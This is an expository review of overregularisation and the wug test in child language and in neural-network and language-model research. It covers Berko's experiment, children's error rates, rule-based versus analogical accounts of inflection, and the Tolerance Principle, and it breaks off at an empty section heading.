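# Overregularisation as a test of whether learned models generalise to new words as people do

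## What overregularisation is and why it is used as a test

Overregularisation is putting a regular ending on a word that has an irregular form, as when an English-speaking child says "goed" for "went". Children start making these errors in their third year, often after months of using the irregular form correctly. In *Overregularization in language acquisition*, Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992) estimated that the errors make up a median of only 2.5% of children's past tenses of irregular verbs. They interest psychologists because the adults around a child do not say "goed", so the child must have built it from something learned about other verbs.

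Children do something similar with words they have never heard. In *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), the psycholinguist Jean Berko described showing children a drawing of a bird-like animal and telling them "This is a wug." She then pointed to two of the animals and asked the children to finish the sentence "There are two ..." About three quarters of the preschoolers and nearly all the first graders said "wugs". "Wug" is a nonce word, a word an experimenter invents so that nobody can have memorised its forms. The task of inflecting such words is now called the wug test.

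Both behaviours later became tests for computer models. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, to produce English past tenses from verb stems. They presented it as an alternative to the idea that speakers know rules. Psychologists and linguists have argued ever since about whether that network, or any of its much larger successors, handles words as people do. Researchers now give large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, much the same test that Berko gave to preschoolers.

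### Regular, productive and default

Inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar, such as past tense on a verb or plural on a noun. Most English verbs are regular, which means they form the past tense predictably, by adding -ed. The ending is pronounced as a "t" sound in "walked", a "d" sound in "jogged" and an extra syllable in "patted", depending on the last sound of the verb. Irregular verbs have past tenses that a learner has to pick up more or less one at a time. "Sink" becomes "sank", "slink" becomes "slunk" and "think" becomes "thought", but "blink", which rhymes with all three, is regular.

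An ending is productive if speakers extend it to new words. As McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020) point out in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, someone who needs a plural for "wug" could treat it like "dog" and "cat" or like "sheep" and "deer". The overwhelming preference for "wugs" shows that the plural -s is productive, unlike the -en of "oxen". Productivity does not depend only on the size of a group. English has about nineteen verbs like "cut" and "bet" that do not change in the past tense, and only about ten in -ing that change to -ang or -ung. Yet the adults in Berko's study often turned the invented verb "gling" into "glang" or "glung", and none of them left the invented "mot" unchanged. Berko's explanation was that the -ing verbs sound so alike, and change so consistently, that new verbs can follow their pattern.

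The default ending is the one that speakers use when nothing about the word favours another. It is clearest when a word sounds irregular but takes the regular ending anyway. An engine "pinged", not "pang", although "ping" rhymes with "sing" and "ring", and a baseball player who hit a catchable fly ball "flied out". In *Words and Rules*, the psychologist Steven Pinker defines "regular" as this default, however many or few words take the ending. The distinction is hard to see in English, where the default is also the majority pattern and more than 99% of nouns take -s. In German, by Pinker's count, only about 7% of nouns take -s, but he holds that it is still the default. Not everyone accepts that claim, or the definition. McCurdy and colleagues note that linguists have no settled definition of regularity, though they treat productivity as a minimum, since an ending that nobody extends to new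 words cannot be regular.

Type frequency is the number of different words that follow a pattern, and token frequency is how often those words occur in speech or text. English irregular verbs are a small minority by type, about 180 against several thousand regulars, but they account for a much larger share of verb tokens. The ten most frequent English verbs, from "be" and "have" down to "see" and "get", are all irregular, and they make up about 69,000 of the words in the million-word collection that Pinker cites. Of the thousand or so verbs that occur only once in that collection, about 98% are regular.

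A learner who counts types therefore finds evidence for -ed in nearly every verb in the vocabulary, while a learner who counts tokens often encounters irregular verbs such as "was", "had" and "said". This difference matters when training a model. The computational linguists Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, showed their network every verb equally often because of evidence that people generalise from types. Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, varied both type and token frequency when training transformers, the network design that large language models also use. Accuracy on regular verbs varied with type frequency and hardly at all with token frequency, while the reverse held for irregular verbs.

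### Two behaviours under one name

A child who says "goed" after hearing "went" many times has failed to retrieve a stored form. In Marcus and colleagues' account, the memory of "went" is still weak, so retrieval sometimes fails and the child falls back on a rule that works for any verb. By contrast, a child who hears "wug" for the first time and says "wugs" has no stored plural to retrieve and makes no error.

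Modelling papers often treat overregularising a known verb and regularising a new one as the same thing. Kirov and Cotterell trained their network on about 3,200 English verbs and tested it on others they had held back. They report that its only errors on the held-back irregular verbs were overregularisations such as "throwed". But the network had never seen "throw", so it had not learned "threw". An English speaker who didn't know the verb would very likely say "throwed" too, and Kirov and Cotterell call the result expected and desirable, because people treat unknown verbs as regular. The result is good evidence about how the network handles new words, but hardly any evidence about why children say "goed".

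The nearer equivalent of "goed" in a network is an item that the network has begun to get right during training and then gets wrong for a while. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, defines overregularisation like this for a network that learns a smooth curve with one stretch shifted away from it. What counts is a temporary slide back towards the smooth curve, after the network has started to learn the shifted stretch. (Sabatelli also warns that the term has nothing to do with "regularisation" in statistics.)

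Whether a form is an overregularisation or a regular ending applied to a new word depends on what the speaker has heard before, which can be hard to establish with children. Berko's cards included the real verb "ring" as well as the invented "gling", and children put the regular ending on both, saying "ringed" and "glinged". She once misread the card and told a child that the bell rang. When asked what the bell did, the child said "It ringed", and he kept saying so after she corrected him. Even this may not have been overregularisation, because no preschooler produced "rang" and Berko could not show that the children knew the word at all. For some of them, "ring" may have been in effect a new verb. When a network's training list is available, the researcher can check which forms it contains.

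### Why new words carry the evidence

Berko argued that a child who says "witches" may have memorised the plural, but a child who says "gutches" as the plural of "gutch", a word Berko made up, must know something that extends beyond the words already learned.

A test on real words alone could have misled Berko. Of the children she asked, 91% could give the plural "glasses", which would suggest that they had mastered the extra syllable English adds after an "s" sound. But only 36% gave "tasses" as the plural of the invented word "tass". Most of the others confidently repeated the word unchanged, as in "two tass". This error is more informative than a correct answer, because many different generalisations would lead a child to say "wugs", but "two tass" points to one in particular. Berko described it as the rule that a final "s"-like sound makes a word plural, which would mean "tass" is plural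 already.

Real words have another drawback for comparing people with a model. Speakers know that the past tense of "walk" is "walked", so it is pointless to ask them how likely another form would be, as *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (2022) explains. An invented word has no established form, so people's answers become the standard. Berko counted both "heafs" and "heaves" as correct plurals of "heaf" because adults had offered both. A model that always gives the regular form may therefore score perfectly on real regular verbs and still differ from people, if many of them say "glang" rather than "glinged".

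Even errors on known words lose most of their value as evidence of generalisation when they come from large language models. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy and colleagues (2021) searched the training text of GPT-2, an early large language model, for the regularised forms of 92 English irregular verbs. They found all of them, including "beginned" and "thinked". A child who says "thinked" is unlikely to have heard it, so the error is evidence of a generalisation, but GPT-2 could have copied the word.

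Researchers have found ways to test language models on words that cannot have appeared in their training text. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses a reserved token, a slot in the model's vocabulary that never occurs in that text. The researchers filled the slot with numbers statistically close to those that represent real words, then varied one component that carries information about sound. As that component changed, all three models shifted between "a" and "an" in front of the made-up word, for which they could not have memorised an article.

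### From people's answers to a claim about a model

These studies typically start by testing how people handle invented words. McCurdy and colleagues, for example, asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. About 45% of the answers ended in -e, about 30% ended in -(e)n, and the rest had various other endings. Treating this pattern as a fact about what German speakers know assumes that they process an invented noun in a survey as they would a new word in conversation. That assumption is not safe. When the same people rated possible plurals instead of producing them, they rated -(e)n highest, and in a third of cases someone rated a form they had not produced above the one they had.

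The next part of the test is a model trained on comparable words. McCurdy and colleagues used a network trained on existing German nouns and their plurals. This assumes that the training list roughly matches what a speaker has heard, both in its mix of words and in how often each one appears. Critics of the 1986 network objected on this point, among others, because its makers had changed the mix of verbs partway through training.

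The researchers then give the model the same words they gave people. This assumes that the words are equally new to both and give both the same information. McCurdy and colleagues presented every noun as neuter to both the speakers and the network, because gender influences the choice of a German plural. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) uses invented words formed by changing the first consonant of real ones. This gives people and models the same task, but each invented word then rhymes with a real word whose ending either could copy.

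Comparing the model's answers with P assumes that something in the model corresponds to a population of speakers, and it is not obvious that a single trained network does. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, found a considerably weaker match with people than Kirov and Cotterell had suggested, and tried treating each of many trained copies as one participant. McCurdy and colleagues did the same with 25 copies that differed only in their random starting weights. About 80% of the copies' answers ended in -e, and -(e)n was rare.

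The last step is to draw a conclusion about either the model or people. One possible conclusion is that this network does not generalise as German speakers do, which assumes that speakers' treatment of 24 one-syllable neuter nouns is representative of how they generalise. The larger conclusion is that human learners must have rules, because a learner without rules cannot produce P. This assumes that the model failed because it lacked rules, and not because it was small or badly trained.

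The history of the subject gives some reason to doubt that one network's failure shows what similar networks will do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince argued in 1988 that the failures of the 1986 network, which by their estimate got only about 67% of English verbs right, would recur in any network of its kind. Kirov and Cotterell's network also had no built-in knowledge of sounds or word structure, and it got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) counters that accuracy was never the main point, and that decades of more powerful networks have still not produced human-like errors. If a network did produce them, it would show that a learner without explicit rules can match the human pattern, but would leave open whether people do it that way.

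### A theory of the mind or a good machine

Kirov and Cotterell ask whether their network learns the correct generalisations and whether it behaves like humans, including in its errors. These questions are easy to confuse because people inflect their own language well, so a model that copied them would do well too. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) review more than 400 papers in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. They separate practical reasons for testing generalisation, which concern where someone can use a system and how it could improve, from cognitive ones. The cognitive reasons include both judging models against people and using models to form hypotheses about people.

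*SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020) was a contest in which entrants built models to produce inflected forms across dozens of languages, and the organisers likened the task to Berko's wug test. Contestants want the right form every time, whereas a model of a five-year-old needs to make the child's mistakes, such as saying "two tass" for "two tasses". Hupkes and colleagues add that human-like generalisation is sometimes the wrong target for engineers, who may want a system that generalises across languages better than people can.

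Recent work on Spanish verbs shows that a model can learn a pattern without extending it to new words as people do. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), the models learned an irregular stem pattern from real verbs, but none of them treated invented verbs the way 107 Spanish speakers had. In *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), the models extended a Spanish stem pattern further than speakers do, which an engineer might well consider a strength.

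## What children and adults do with irregular and invented words

### Berko's experiment

Berko began with a list of the 1,000 words that first-graders use most, to find out which endings they already knew. She then made up words that sounded like possible English and put them on 27 brightly coloured picture cards. One card showed a man standing on the ceiling, and Berko read out, "This is a man who knows how to bing." She added that he did the same thing yesterday, and the child had to finish the sentence "Yesterday he ..." She gave the whole test to 80 children aged four to seven, and half of the inflection questions to another 14 in a pilot. Twelve adults, all college graduates, also took the whole test, and she counted their answers as correct.

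The children could add a plain "t" or "d" sound to a new verb. For "rick", 73% said "ricked". Verbs that already end in "t" or "d" need an extra syllable, and most children failed on these. Only 33% said "motted" and 31% "bodded", though 73% could say "melted". The usual mistake was to repeat the verb, as in "yesterday he bod", much as they said "two tass" for the plural. For "spow", 52% said "spowed". English allows either a "t" or a "d" sound after a vowel, but no child chose "t". Berko concluded that the children's rule was to add "d", which comes out as "t" after a sound like "k" because English speakers can't say it any other way.

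Two of the invented verbs, "gling" and "bing", tested whether speakers would extend an irregular pattern. Nine of the 12 adults said "glang" or "glung", and six said "bang" or "bung". Of the 86 children who answered these items, one said "bang", one said "glang" and two said "glanged", which changes the vowel and adds the regular ending. Kodner and Khalifa (2022), in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*, report that the other 83 said "glinged" or refused to answer. Berko never gives that figure, which is 86 minus the three children who said "glang" or "glanged", and the 83 children's answers may have been more varied. She scored 77% of the children correct on "gling", so only about 65 of them can have said "glinged". She also mentions children who avoided past-tense questions with answers like "he was ricking".

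Adults and children differed in the same way on the invented noun "heaf". Five of the 12 adults gave its plural as "heaves", following the pattern of "knife" and "knives", but only three of 89 children did.

### How often children say "goed"

Berko's cards provide little evidence of how often children make such errors in ordinary talk. *Overregularization in language acquisition* measured this in transcripts of 83 children, which contained 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs. Its error rate is the number of overregularised forms divided by the total number of overregularised and correct forms. A sentence like "yesterday he come" is not counted, because the child has not put the verb in the past tense.

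Children's overregularisation rates vary widely around the median of 2.5%. *Overregularization* (Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, 1990), an earlier version of the study with 69 children, gives rates for individuals. A boy known as Adam overregularised 2% of the time and a girl known as Sarah 3%, but Abe, whose father recorded him from the age of two and a half to five, did so 23% of the time. Children make these errors at a fairly steady rate into school age and with most irregular verbs, but less often with verbs whose irregular past tense their parents use often. Abe got "said" wrong three times in 280, and "threw" 12 times in 17.

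This fits Marcus and colleagues' view that children say "goed" when they fail to retrieve "went". In their account, a principle called blocking stops the -ed rule from applying when the child does retrieve the irregular form. Each time a child hears "went", the memory grows stronger, so the errors fade without correction. Correction itself seems to do little. In one conversation that Marcus and colleagues reproduce, an adult twice offered "held", and the child went on saying that the teacher "holded" the baby rabbits.

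Maratsos argued in a 2000 reanalysis, *More overregularizations after all*, that average error rates are low partly because recordings catch so little of what a child says. Under the competition account, the rival to blocking, a child who knows both "saw" and "seed" accepts both for a while and gives up "seed" only after hearing "saw" many times. If the child starts by choosing evenly between them and the errors then decline steadily to zero, the error rate averages 25% over that period, which should be easy to notice. But with a verb as common as "see" the period may last only weeks, and Adam's recordings ran to about 45 minutes a week, perhaps 2% of his speech, so the errors would almost disappear in a record spanning three years.

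The usual error rate pools every use of every verb, so a verb that a child says constantly outweighs dozens of others and can hide errors on rarer ones. In Abe's record, "say", with hardly any errors, counted for almost twice as much as all the verbs that appeared fewer than ten times combined. For Adam, Maratsos found an overall rate of 3.6% but a rate of 54% for the verbs that appeared one to nine times, which made up 22 of Adam's 53 irregular verbs. Marcus and colleagues had excluded such verbs because a single mistake on a verb that occurs only twice raises its error rate from 0 to 50%. Maratsos replied that an average over 22 verbs is much more reliable than the rate for any one of them.

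High error rates would also be consistent with blocking if the errors came before the child had learned the irregular form. Abe's recordings are evidence against this, because he used "ate" in the first month and kept overregularising "eat" for months afterwards. Of the verbs recorded often enough to follow over time, only "fall" showed the sudden stop that blocking predicts.

Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, analysed 330 hours of conversation between a boy they call Brian and his mother, recorded from when he was two until he was nearly four. They estimate that the recordings hold 8 to 10% of what he said and heard in that time. Brian produced 1,263 correct irregular past tenses and 107 overregularised ones, a rate of 7.8%. The rate averaged 23% for verbs he used fewer than ten times in the recordings,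 about 14% for verbs he used 10 to 99 times, and under 2% for the four he used most. As in the larger study, he made fewer errors on verbs his mother used often.

Blocking does not easily explain how long some errors lasted. Brian first said "goed" at two years and ten months. By then the recordings contained 1,040 uses of "went" by his mother, so he had probably heard it about ten thousand times. He had also said "went" himself, but he still produced "goed" on and off for about two months. Errors with "come" continued for almost a year.

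This evidence comes from one child, who made more errors than most. His highest error rate in 50 samples was 43.5%, and a maximum picked out afterwards tends to overstate the error rate, as Marcus and colleagues point out about their own figures. No one knows how many times a child should need to hear "went" to remember it, and Maslen and colleagues admit that any cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Still, their data and Maratsos's make it hard to argue that errors are rare for every verb a child has learned. The two sides agree that children have lower error rates on frequent verbs and produce more correct forms than errors overall. Separate rates for rare and common verbs are therefore a better basis for comparing a model with children than a single average.

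### U-shaped learning

Overregularisation errors tend to follow a period of correct use, so a plot of the share of correct forms against age starts high, falls and rises again. Psychologists call this U-shaped learning. Children use "went" and "goed" during the same period, often in the same recording, so textbooks are wrong to describe a deep fall in which "goed" temporarily replaces "went".

Even a shallow dip is hard to establish, because a child who errs on only a few verbs in a hundred may make no errors in a short early transcript by luck. Marcus and colleagues tested for this by calculating the chance of n correct forms in a row at a constant error rate p, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Adam produced 424 correct forms before his first error, and at his overall error rate of 1.8% the chance of such a run is about 0.0006. For Sarah, who produced 253, it is 0.0004. So these two children did get worse.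 For the other three whose recordings began early enough, the data could not rule out luck. Eve, for example, had produced only eight irregular forms before her first error. Adam's errors were not confined to newly learned verbs, because he had earlier used the correct form of 15 of the 23 verbs he overregularised.

*U-shaped learning and frequency effects in a multi-layered perceptron* (Plunkett and Marchman, 1991) shifted attention from a single large dip in accuracy on irregular verbs to many small ones. *Selective attention in the acquisition of the past tense* (Jackson, Constandse and Cottrell, 1996) distinguishes "macro" U-shaped development, in which the child suddenly starts putting -ed on every irregular verb, from "micro" U-shaped development, in which the child regularises some irregular verbs while producing others correctly. Jackson and colleagues judge that the micro pattern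 describes children better.

Under the looser definition, one correct use followed by one error is enough to make a verb U-shaped, and Marcus and colleagues object that a series of coin flips would also qualify. Abe mastered "eat" after a period of errors and rarely got "say" wrong, but his error rate for "win" rose and fell with no clear trend. Marcus and colleagues called most of his verb records chaotic. Maratsos disagreed, because verb frequency explains a good deal of the variation and vowel frequency explains some of the rest. Abe tended to prefer whichever form had the vowel he used more often, which favoured "comed" over "came" but "found" over "finded".

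Researchers also disagree about why the dip begins when it does. Marcus and colleagues found that errors appear when children start marking the past tense reliably on regular verbs, and that they do not follow increases in the number or proportion of regular verbs. Brian's plurals suggest otherwise. He began making errors like "mans" three months before errors like "goed". When the plural errors began, the recordings show him using about 35 different regular plurals in a month and no regular past tenses, as expected if a large stock of regular words drives the errors. In a 1995 study of ten children, Marcus had found no significant difference between the error rates for plurals and past tenses, but his recordings were much sparser.

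### Errors that children rarely make

A child can also put -ed on a form that is already past, as in "ated" or "wented". Marcus and colleagues counted 117 of these blends among 11,514 irregular past tenses, and 95 of them came from one child, Abe. The other 68 children produced 22 in more than 9,000 forms. Brian made 16 of those, and ten of his were "droved".

Blends are rare, but they challenge the blocking account. A child who says "droved" must have retrieved "drove", which should have stopped the rule from adding "-ed". Marcus and colleagues suggest that the child sometimes retrieves the form without the information that it is past, and so treats it as a plain verb. This could well explain an occasional slip. Maslen and colleagues doubt that it explains "droved", since Brian already knew "drive" and all but one of his errors on that verb were blends.

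Over-irregularisation is rarer still. Xu and Pinker (1995), in *Weird past tense forms*, searched about 20,000 past tenses and participles from nine children for forms such as "brang" for "brought", "wope" for "wiped" and "walken" for "walked". These errors made up about 0.2% of the opportunities. Children never distorted a word beyond recognition, as in "membled" for "mailed", an error that Kodner and Khalifa attribute to early neural networks. Even using the low estimate of 2.5% for overregularisation, children err towards the regular pattern more than ten times as often as away from it. Kodner and Khalifa cite a similar gap in German children's participles, with error rates of about 10% towards the regular pattern and under 1% away from it. This imbalance is a stricter test of a model than its total number of errors, because a model could make as many errors as a child but of the wrong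 kind.

### Why adults and children may treat invented words differently

Berko thought the children did not say "glang" because they had not yet learned the pattern behind it. Even among the first-graders, only a quarter produced "rang" for the real verb "ring". But she tested only one real verb of this kind, and Marcus and colleagues found that children overregularise a verb less when it sounds like other irregular verbs. Similar-sounding verbs seem to help children remember irregular forms they have already heard, but not to lead them to invent new ones.

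Adults and children may also be doing different tasks. Kodner and Khalifa cite work suggesting that many adults treat the wug test as a game that calls for clever analogies, whereas many of Berko's children thought she was teaching them real English words. If adults are playing such a game, "glung" reflects the experiment more than it reflects how they handle a new verb in conversation. But the pattern also attracts words outside the laboratory, as in Berko's example of "string", whose past tense varied between regular and irregular forms before settling on "strung". Kodner and Khalifa leave open whether adults and children differ because of what they know or because of the design of the experiment.

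How the question is asked can also change answers about real verbs. An experimenter usually says the verb just before asking for its past tense, which may bring the regular form to mind. In experiments of this type that Marcus and colleagues review, children of three and four overregularised 29% of the time and children of five and six 49%, far above the rates in conversation. Adults under time pressure did so on 6% to 31% of trials, depending on the type of verb, although a very rough estimate of their rate in conversation is about four times in 100,000. A model that is given a verb and must return its past tense is in much the same position as the people in these experiments, so its error rate on real verbs is not directly comparable with the 2.5% from children's everyday speech.

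Kodner and Khalifa point to an experiment in which people, given a scale, rated some whole numbers as more even than others, although every whole number is either even or odd. Graded ratings of "glinged" and "glung" may therefore partly reflect the scale, and do not by themselves show that speakers' knowledge is graded.

Models' responses to invented English verbs are still usually compared with those of adults. A close match shows that a model behaves like adults in an experiment, but does not show that it would have behaved like a four-year-old earlier in training. Kodner and Khalifa wanted a comparison with children for their 2022 contest, so they used only real words. Entrants trained their systems on words from speech addressed to children, and the organisers compared the systems' errors on unseen real words with the errors that children are known to make.

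## How a speaker might inflect a new word: rules, graded rules and analogy

Someone who needs the past tense of the invented verb "gleed" might say "gleeded", following "need" and "want", or "gled", following "bleed" and "breed". According to the dual-route account, a rule produces "gleeded", while "gled" comes from memory of verbs like "bleed". Other theories derive both forms from rules, or both from the speaker's knowledge of similar verbs. All of these theories allow either form, so one person's answer to one verb can't distinguish between them. They differ in their predictions of how often people will choose each form and how that will change from verb to verb.

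### One rule and a memory

In the dual-route account, the -ed rule applies to any verb, whatever it sounds like, unless the speaker retrieves an irregular form that blocks it. The account goes back to *On Language and Connectionism*, Pinker and Prince's critique of the 1986 network. Prasada and Pinker (1993) described it in detail and tested it in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, and Marcus and colleagues use it to explain "goed".

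The memory can't be a plain list, because people extend families of similar irregular verbs to new words, as Berko's adults did with "gling". Prasada and Pinker also doubt that a rule could describe a family. A rule that changes "i" to "a" between a consonant cluster and "ng" works for "spring", but it wrongly covers "bring" and "fling" and misses "swim" and "begin". They propose that irregular forms overlap in memory, so people can inflect a new verb like the verbs it resembles.

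Speakers have no stored past tense for "gleed", but they do remember "bled", "bred", "led", "fed" and "sped". These may bring "gled" to mind, which then competes with the rule and may block it. Otherwise the speaker says "gleeded". On this account, speakers should be more likely to produce forms like "gled" the more closely a new verb resembles an irregular family, but the number of similar regular verbs should make little or no difference to how likely they are to add -ed.

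Prasada and Pinker tested both parts of this with 60 nonce verbs. Thirty ranged from close to an irregular family ("spling") to far from any ("nist"). The other thirty ranged from "plip", which rhymes with 18 common regular verbs, to "ploamph", which breaks the sound patterns of English. Twenty-four people wrote in the past tenses, giving an average of 5.9 forms without a plain -ed for the ten verbs closest to an irregular family and 3.7 for the ten farthest away. They gave -ed forms 9.5 times out of 10 for verbs like "plip" and 8.9 times for verbs like "ploamph", a difference small enough to be due to chance.

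The ratings were less clear. People rated forms like "ploamphed" below forms like "plipped", but the gap between the bare stems was even larger, so Prasada and Pinker attributed the lower ratings to the odd sound of the word. Once they had adjusted for the stem's rating, distance from known regular verbs had no detectable effect on the ratings of -ed forms, while distance from irregular families still lowered the ratings of vowel-change forms. The adjustment is reasonable, but the case for a rule then rests on a failure to find an effect among 30 verbs.

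Most people dislike both "stridden" and "strided" as ways to complete "I stride, I strode, I have ...". This is a problem for the account, because if people applied the regular rule whenever memory failed, "strided" should sound fine. Prasada and Pinker suggest that similar irregular verbs influence a rare verb strongly enough to inhibit the rule without supplying a usable form.

They also distinguish two versions of their theory. In the strict version, speakers never store regular past tenses, so similar regular verbs can't help them inflect a new one. In the looser version, speakers may store some regular past tenses and get mild help from them, but -ed never fails just because a verb sounds unlike any the speaker knows. Much of the later argument is about which version a given result counts against.

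### Many rules, each with a score

The Minimal Generalization Learner has no memory for irregular verbs and inflects every verb by rule. *Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) describes how the program builds these rules from pairs of present and past forms.

The program starts with rules that each cover a single word. From "miss" and "missed" it derives "add a 't' sound after 'miss'", and from "press" and "pressed" a matching rule for "press". When two rules make the same change, the program merges them. It works outwards from the change, keeping the sounds the two words share, here the "s". At the first mismatch it keeps only the features the two sounds have in common, which for the vowels of "miss" and "press" means roughly "a short vowel made at the front of the mouth". It replaces everything farther out with a blank that matches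 anything. The generalisation is "minimal" because the merged rule is the narrowest that covers both words. The program then merges the merged rules, and the broadest rule that results adds -ed to any verb.

The program derives the rule that would turn "gleed" into "gled" by merging pairs such as "bleed"–"bled" and "breed"–"bred". These verbs end in "d", and "l" and "r" belong to the same class of sounds, so the merged rule changes "ee" to a short "e" between "l" or "r" and a final "d". Both verbs also begin with "b", but the program discards that sound because it lies beyond the first mismatch. The rule therefore also fits "lead", "read" and "gleed".

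Each rule gets a score. Its scope is the number of known verbs it could apply to, its hits are the verbs for which it gives the right past tense, and its reliability is hits divided by scope. But 5 right out of 5 is weaker evidence than 990 out of 1,000, so the program shrinks the reliability of rules that rest on few verbs:

p* = (hits + 0.5) / (scope + 1)

confidence = p* − z × √( p*(1 − p*) / scope )

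The value of z sets how severe the correction is. With z at 1, the rule that is right 5 times out of 5 gets a confidence of 0.79, and the one that is right 990 times out of 1,000 gets 0.99.

The same arithmetic gives rough scores for the past tense of "gleed". The vowel-change rule is right for "read", "lead", "bleed", "breed", "mislead" and "misread" and wrong for "plead", if we take "pleaded" as its past tense. Six hits in a scope of seven give a confidence of 0.66. The training list that Albright and Hayes used has 4,253 verbs, of which 218 are irregular, so the rule that adds -ed to everything has 4,035 hits and a confidence of about 0.95. The program gives both forms a score. For each possible change, it finds the rule with the highest confidence that fits the word and gives the resulting form that rule's score, so "gleeded" comes first and "gled" comes second with a fairly high score.

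The program can cover the three pronunciations of -ed with one rule because it also learns rules of sound. If it adds a "d" sound to "need" and gets "needd", it compares this with the real form "needed" and infers that English inserts a vowel there. It can do this only because Albright and Hayes give it a list of sound sequences that English forbids. They justify this by citing evidence that infants know which sequences are legal well before they learn to inflect words.

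The program's most distinctive prediction is that some regular past tenses of new verbs should sound better to people than others. English verbs that end in "f", "th", "s" or "sh" sounds are always regular, so the program learns a rule for them that has a higher confidence than the general rule. Albright and Hayes call a group of verbs within which one change is unusually dependable an island of reliability. The invented verb "blafe" belongs to such an island and "gleed" does not, so "blafed" should sound better than "gleeded", although both add -ed. There are also irregular islands, such as the one that makes "splung" a good past tense for "spling".

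Merging can produce rules that are too broad. Given "burn"–"burnt", the program can combine that verb with "miss" and "laugh" into a rule that adds "t" after any consonant. In an example that Albright and Hayes work through, this rule gives the right form for 301 of the 511 verbs it could apply to, and it makes "prant" a fairly acceptable past tense of "pran". They thought "prant" absurd and added a penalty for any rule whose successes nearly all come from a narrower rule inside it. But their participants gave forms like "prant" surprisingly high ratings, and the program matched people best without the penalty. Albright and Hayes suspect that the ratings are an artefact, since Americans mostly see "burnt" in literary writing and may find it prestigious.

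### Summed similarity to stored verbs

The Generalized Context Model has no rules of any kind. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed it to explain how people sort things into categories, and Albright and Hayes adapted it to past tenses as a pure version of analogy. It stores every known verb along with the change that verb makes. To inflect a new verb i, it measures the distance d between i and each stored verb j, and turns distance into similarity:

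similarity(i, j) = e^(−c × d(i, j))

The number e is about 2.718, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The model adds up the new word's similarities to all the stored verbs that make a given change. In Nosofsky's choice rule, the probability of that change is this sum divided by the sum for all stored verbs.

Suppose that c is 1, that each added, missing or different sound counts as a distance of 1, and that a small memory holds 14 verbs. "Bleed" and "lead" are one sound away from "gleed" and contribute 0.37 each, while "breed", "read", "feed" and "speed" are two away and contribute 0.14 each. The total for "gled" is about 1.28. Among the regular verbs, "plead", "gleam", "glean" and "glide" are one sound away and "need", "heed", "seed" and "weed" are two away, for a total of about 2.01. "Gled" therefore gets a probability of 39%. Adding a hundred regular verbs that are four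 sounds away, such as "walk", lowers this to 25%, even though each contributes less than 0.02. The real version uses thousands of verbs and a finer measure of distance that treats some pairs of sounds as more alike than others.

When the past tense is chosen by analogy, "gleam" counts towards "gleeded" because it shares its first three sounds with "gleed", though the English past tense doesn't depend on how a verb begins. "Glide" counts because it shares the first two sounds and the last, and "heed" because it rhymes. Blything, Ambridge and Lieven (2018), in *Children's Acquisition of the English Past-Tense*, call this variegated similarity, since each stored verb can resemble the new one in its own way. Graded rules use structured similarity, in which every verb that supports a form must share the same stretch of sound next to the change.

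Both programs can count each word once (type frequency) or weight it by how often it occurs (token frequency). Albright and Hayes counted each verb once, so "have" weighed no more than "bleed". Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) ran both programs both ways in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*.

The Generalized Context Model and neural networks are both forms of the single-route account. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, summarise the contrast with the dual-route account. If a separate rule handles regular verbs, children should acquire it suddenly and apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means. If one network handles all verbs, regular inflection should emerge gradually and be sensitive to a verb's sound and meaning.

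### How many exceptions a rule can bear

None of this explains how a child decides that -ed is a rule to begin with. Yang (2005), in *On productivity*, proposed a test called the Tolerance Principle. A rule that could apply to N words is productive only if the number of exceptions is no more than N divided by its natural logarithm:

e ≤ N / ln N

Albright and Hayes's list has 4,253 verbs, so ln N is about 8.36 and the threshold, N / ln N, is about 509. The list includes 218 irregular verbs, well below the threshold, so -ed passes, and a speaker who relies on it will say "gleeded".

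The formula comes from an argument about search time. The argument assumes that a speaker without a rule looks for a past tense by going down a list of verbs from most to least frequent. Given the way word frequencies usually fall off, this takes about N / ln N steps on average. A speaker with a rule first checks a list of exceptions, and applies the rule if the verb isn't on it. With 218 exceptions, this takes about 209 steps on average instead of 509, so the rule saves time. When the number of exceptions passes the threshold, memorising every past tense would be at least as fast.

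N is the number of verbs that a learner knows, and early vocabularies contain many irregular verbs. A child who knows 100 verbs can tolerate about 21 exceptions, so if 40 of those verbs are irregular, -ed would not yet be productive. At 1,000 verbs the threshold is about 145. The rule should become productive somewhere between those two vocabulary sizes, and errors like "goed" should then begin. The threshold for nine words is 4.1, and children who learned nine nonsense nouns behaved as the formula predicts. When five nouns took the regular ending and four were exceptions, the children put the regular ending on every new noun. When three were regular and six were exceptions, they did not. The evidence from real past tenses is disputed, and some researchers who have checked the principle against records of children's speech conclude that its original form doesn't explain how children learn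 rules.

The choice of N also needs justifying, because the formula does not determine which set of words a speaker uses. Among the seven verbs that have "ee" between "l" or "r" and a final "d", six change the vowel and only "plead" does not. One exception is below the threshold of 3.6 for seven verbs, so this group, taken on its own, would make the vowel change productive, and a speaker should say "gled".

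### What adults did with 58 invented verbs

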